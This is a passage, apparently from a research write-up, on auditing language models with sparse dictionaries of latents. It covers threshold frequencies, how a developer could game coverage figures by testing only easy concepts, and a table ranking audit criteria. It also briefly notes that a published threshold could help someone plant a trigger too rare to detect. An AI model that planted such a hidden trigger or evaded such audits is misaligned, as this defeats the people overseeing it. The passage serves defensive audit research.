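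The usual threshold, the frequency at which half of the tested concepts have a latent, is too lenient for an auditor because the other half have none. Developers could also publish the frequency at which 90% or 95% have one. These figures would be hard to interpret without the training data, the number of alive latents, the list of tested concepts and the test for whether a latent is specific enough.

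A developer could make the threshold look better by testing only easy concepts, such as fruits and chemical elements. To prevent this, the auditor could choose the test concepts after training and include some that are abstract or specific to conversations. With 100 concepts of similar frequency, the auditor could estimate to within about 10 percentage points what share have a latent.

Auditors who don't know the threshold are more likely to trust a search that finds nothing. Publishing it might help someone plant a trigger too rare for the dictionary to detect, but such a person would probably choose a very rare phrase anyway.

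Even an honest threshold applies only to concepts like those tested and to text like the training data.

### A ranking by audit purpose

No criterion is best for every audit. The ranking below follows from the arguments in this section, and no experiment has tested it.

| Purpose of the audit | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a known danger | A probe | A guaranteed latent with tested recall |
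| Explain behaviour in one domain | A separate dictionary alongside the general one | A general dictionary with risk weights |
| Search for unlisted dangers | Lowest average loss, with great width and varied data | Latents reserved for differences between models |
| Assess a dictionary's coverage | A threshold frequency and a list chosen by the auditor | A guarantee for a list chosen by the developer |

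The third row matters most when choosing a general dictionary, because the other purposes can be served in other ways without taking up any of its latents. This favours the criterion researchers already use, but with better data and much more disclosure.

Risk weights may be more useful for planning an audit than for training a dictionary. They can help an auditor decide which probes to build first and how many examples to collect for each. A mistaken weight used this way would waste some work but would not cause another concept to lose its latent.

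Minimax is a good way to report results for a known list, though it isn't the first choice for any of these purposes. If a dictionary detects 59 of 60 listed dangers perfectly and never detects the last, an auditor needs to see its worst recall (zero) as well as its average recall (98%).
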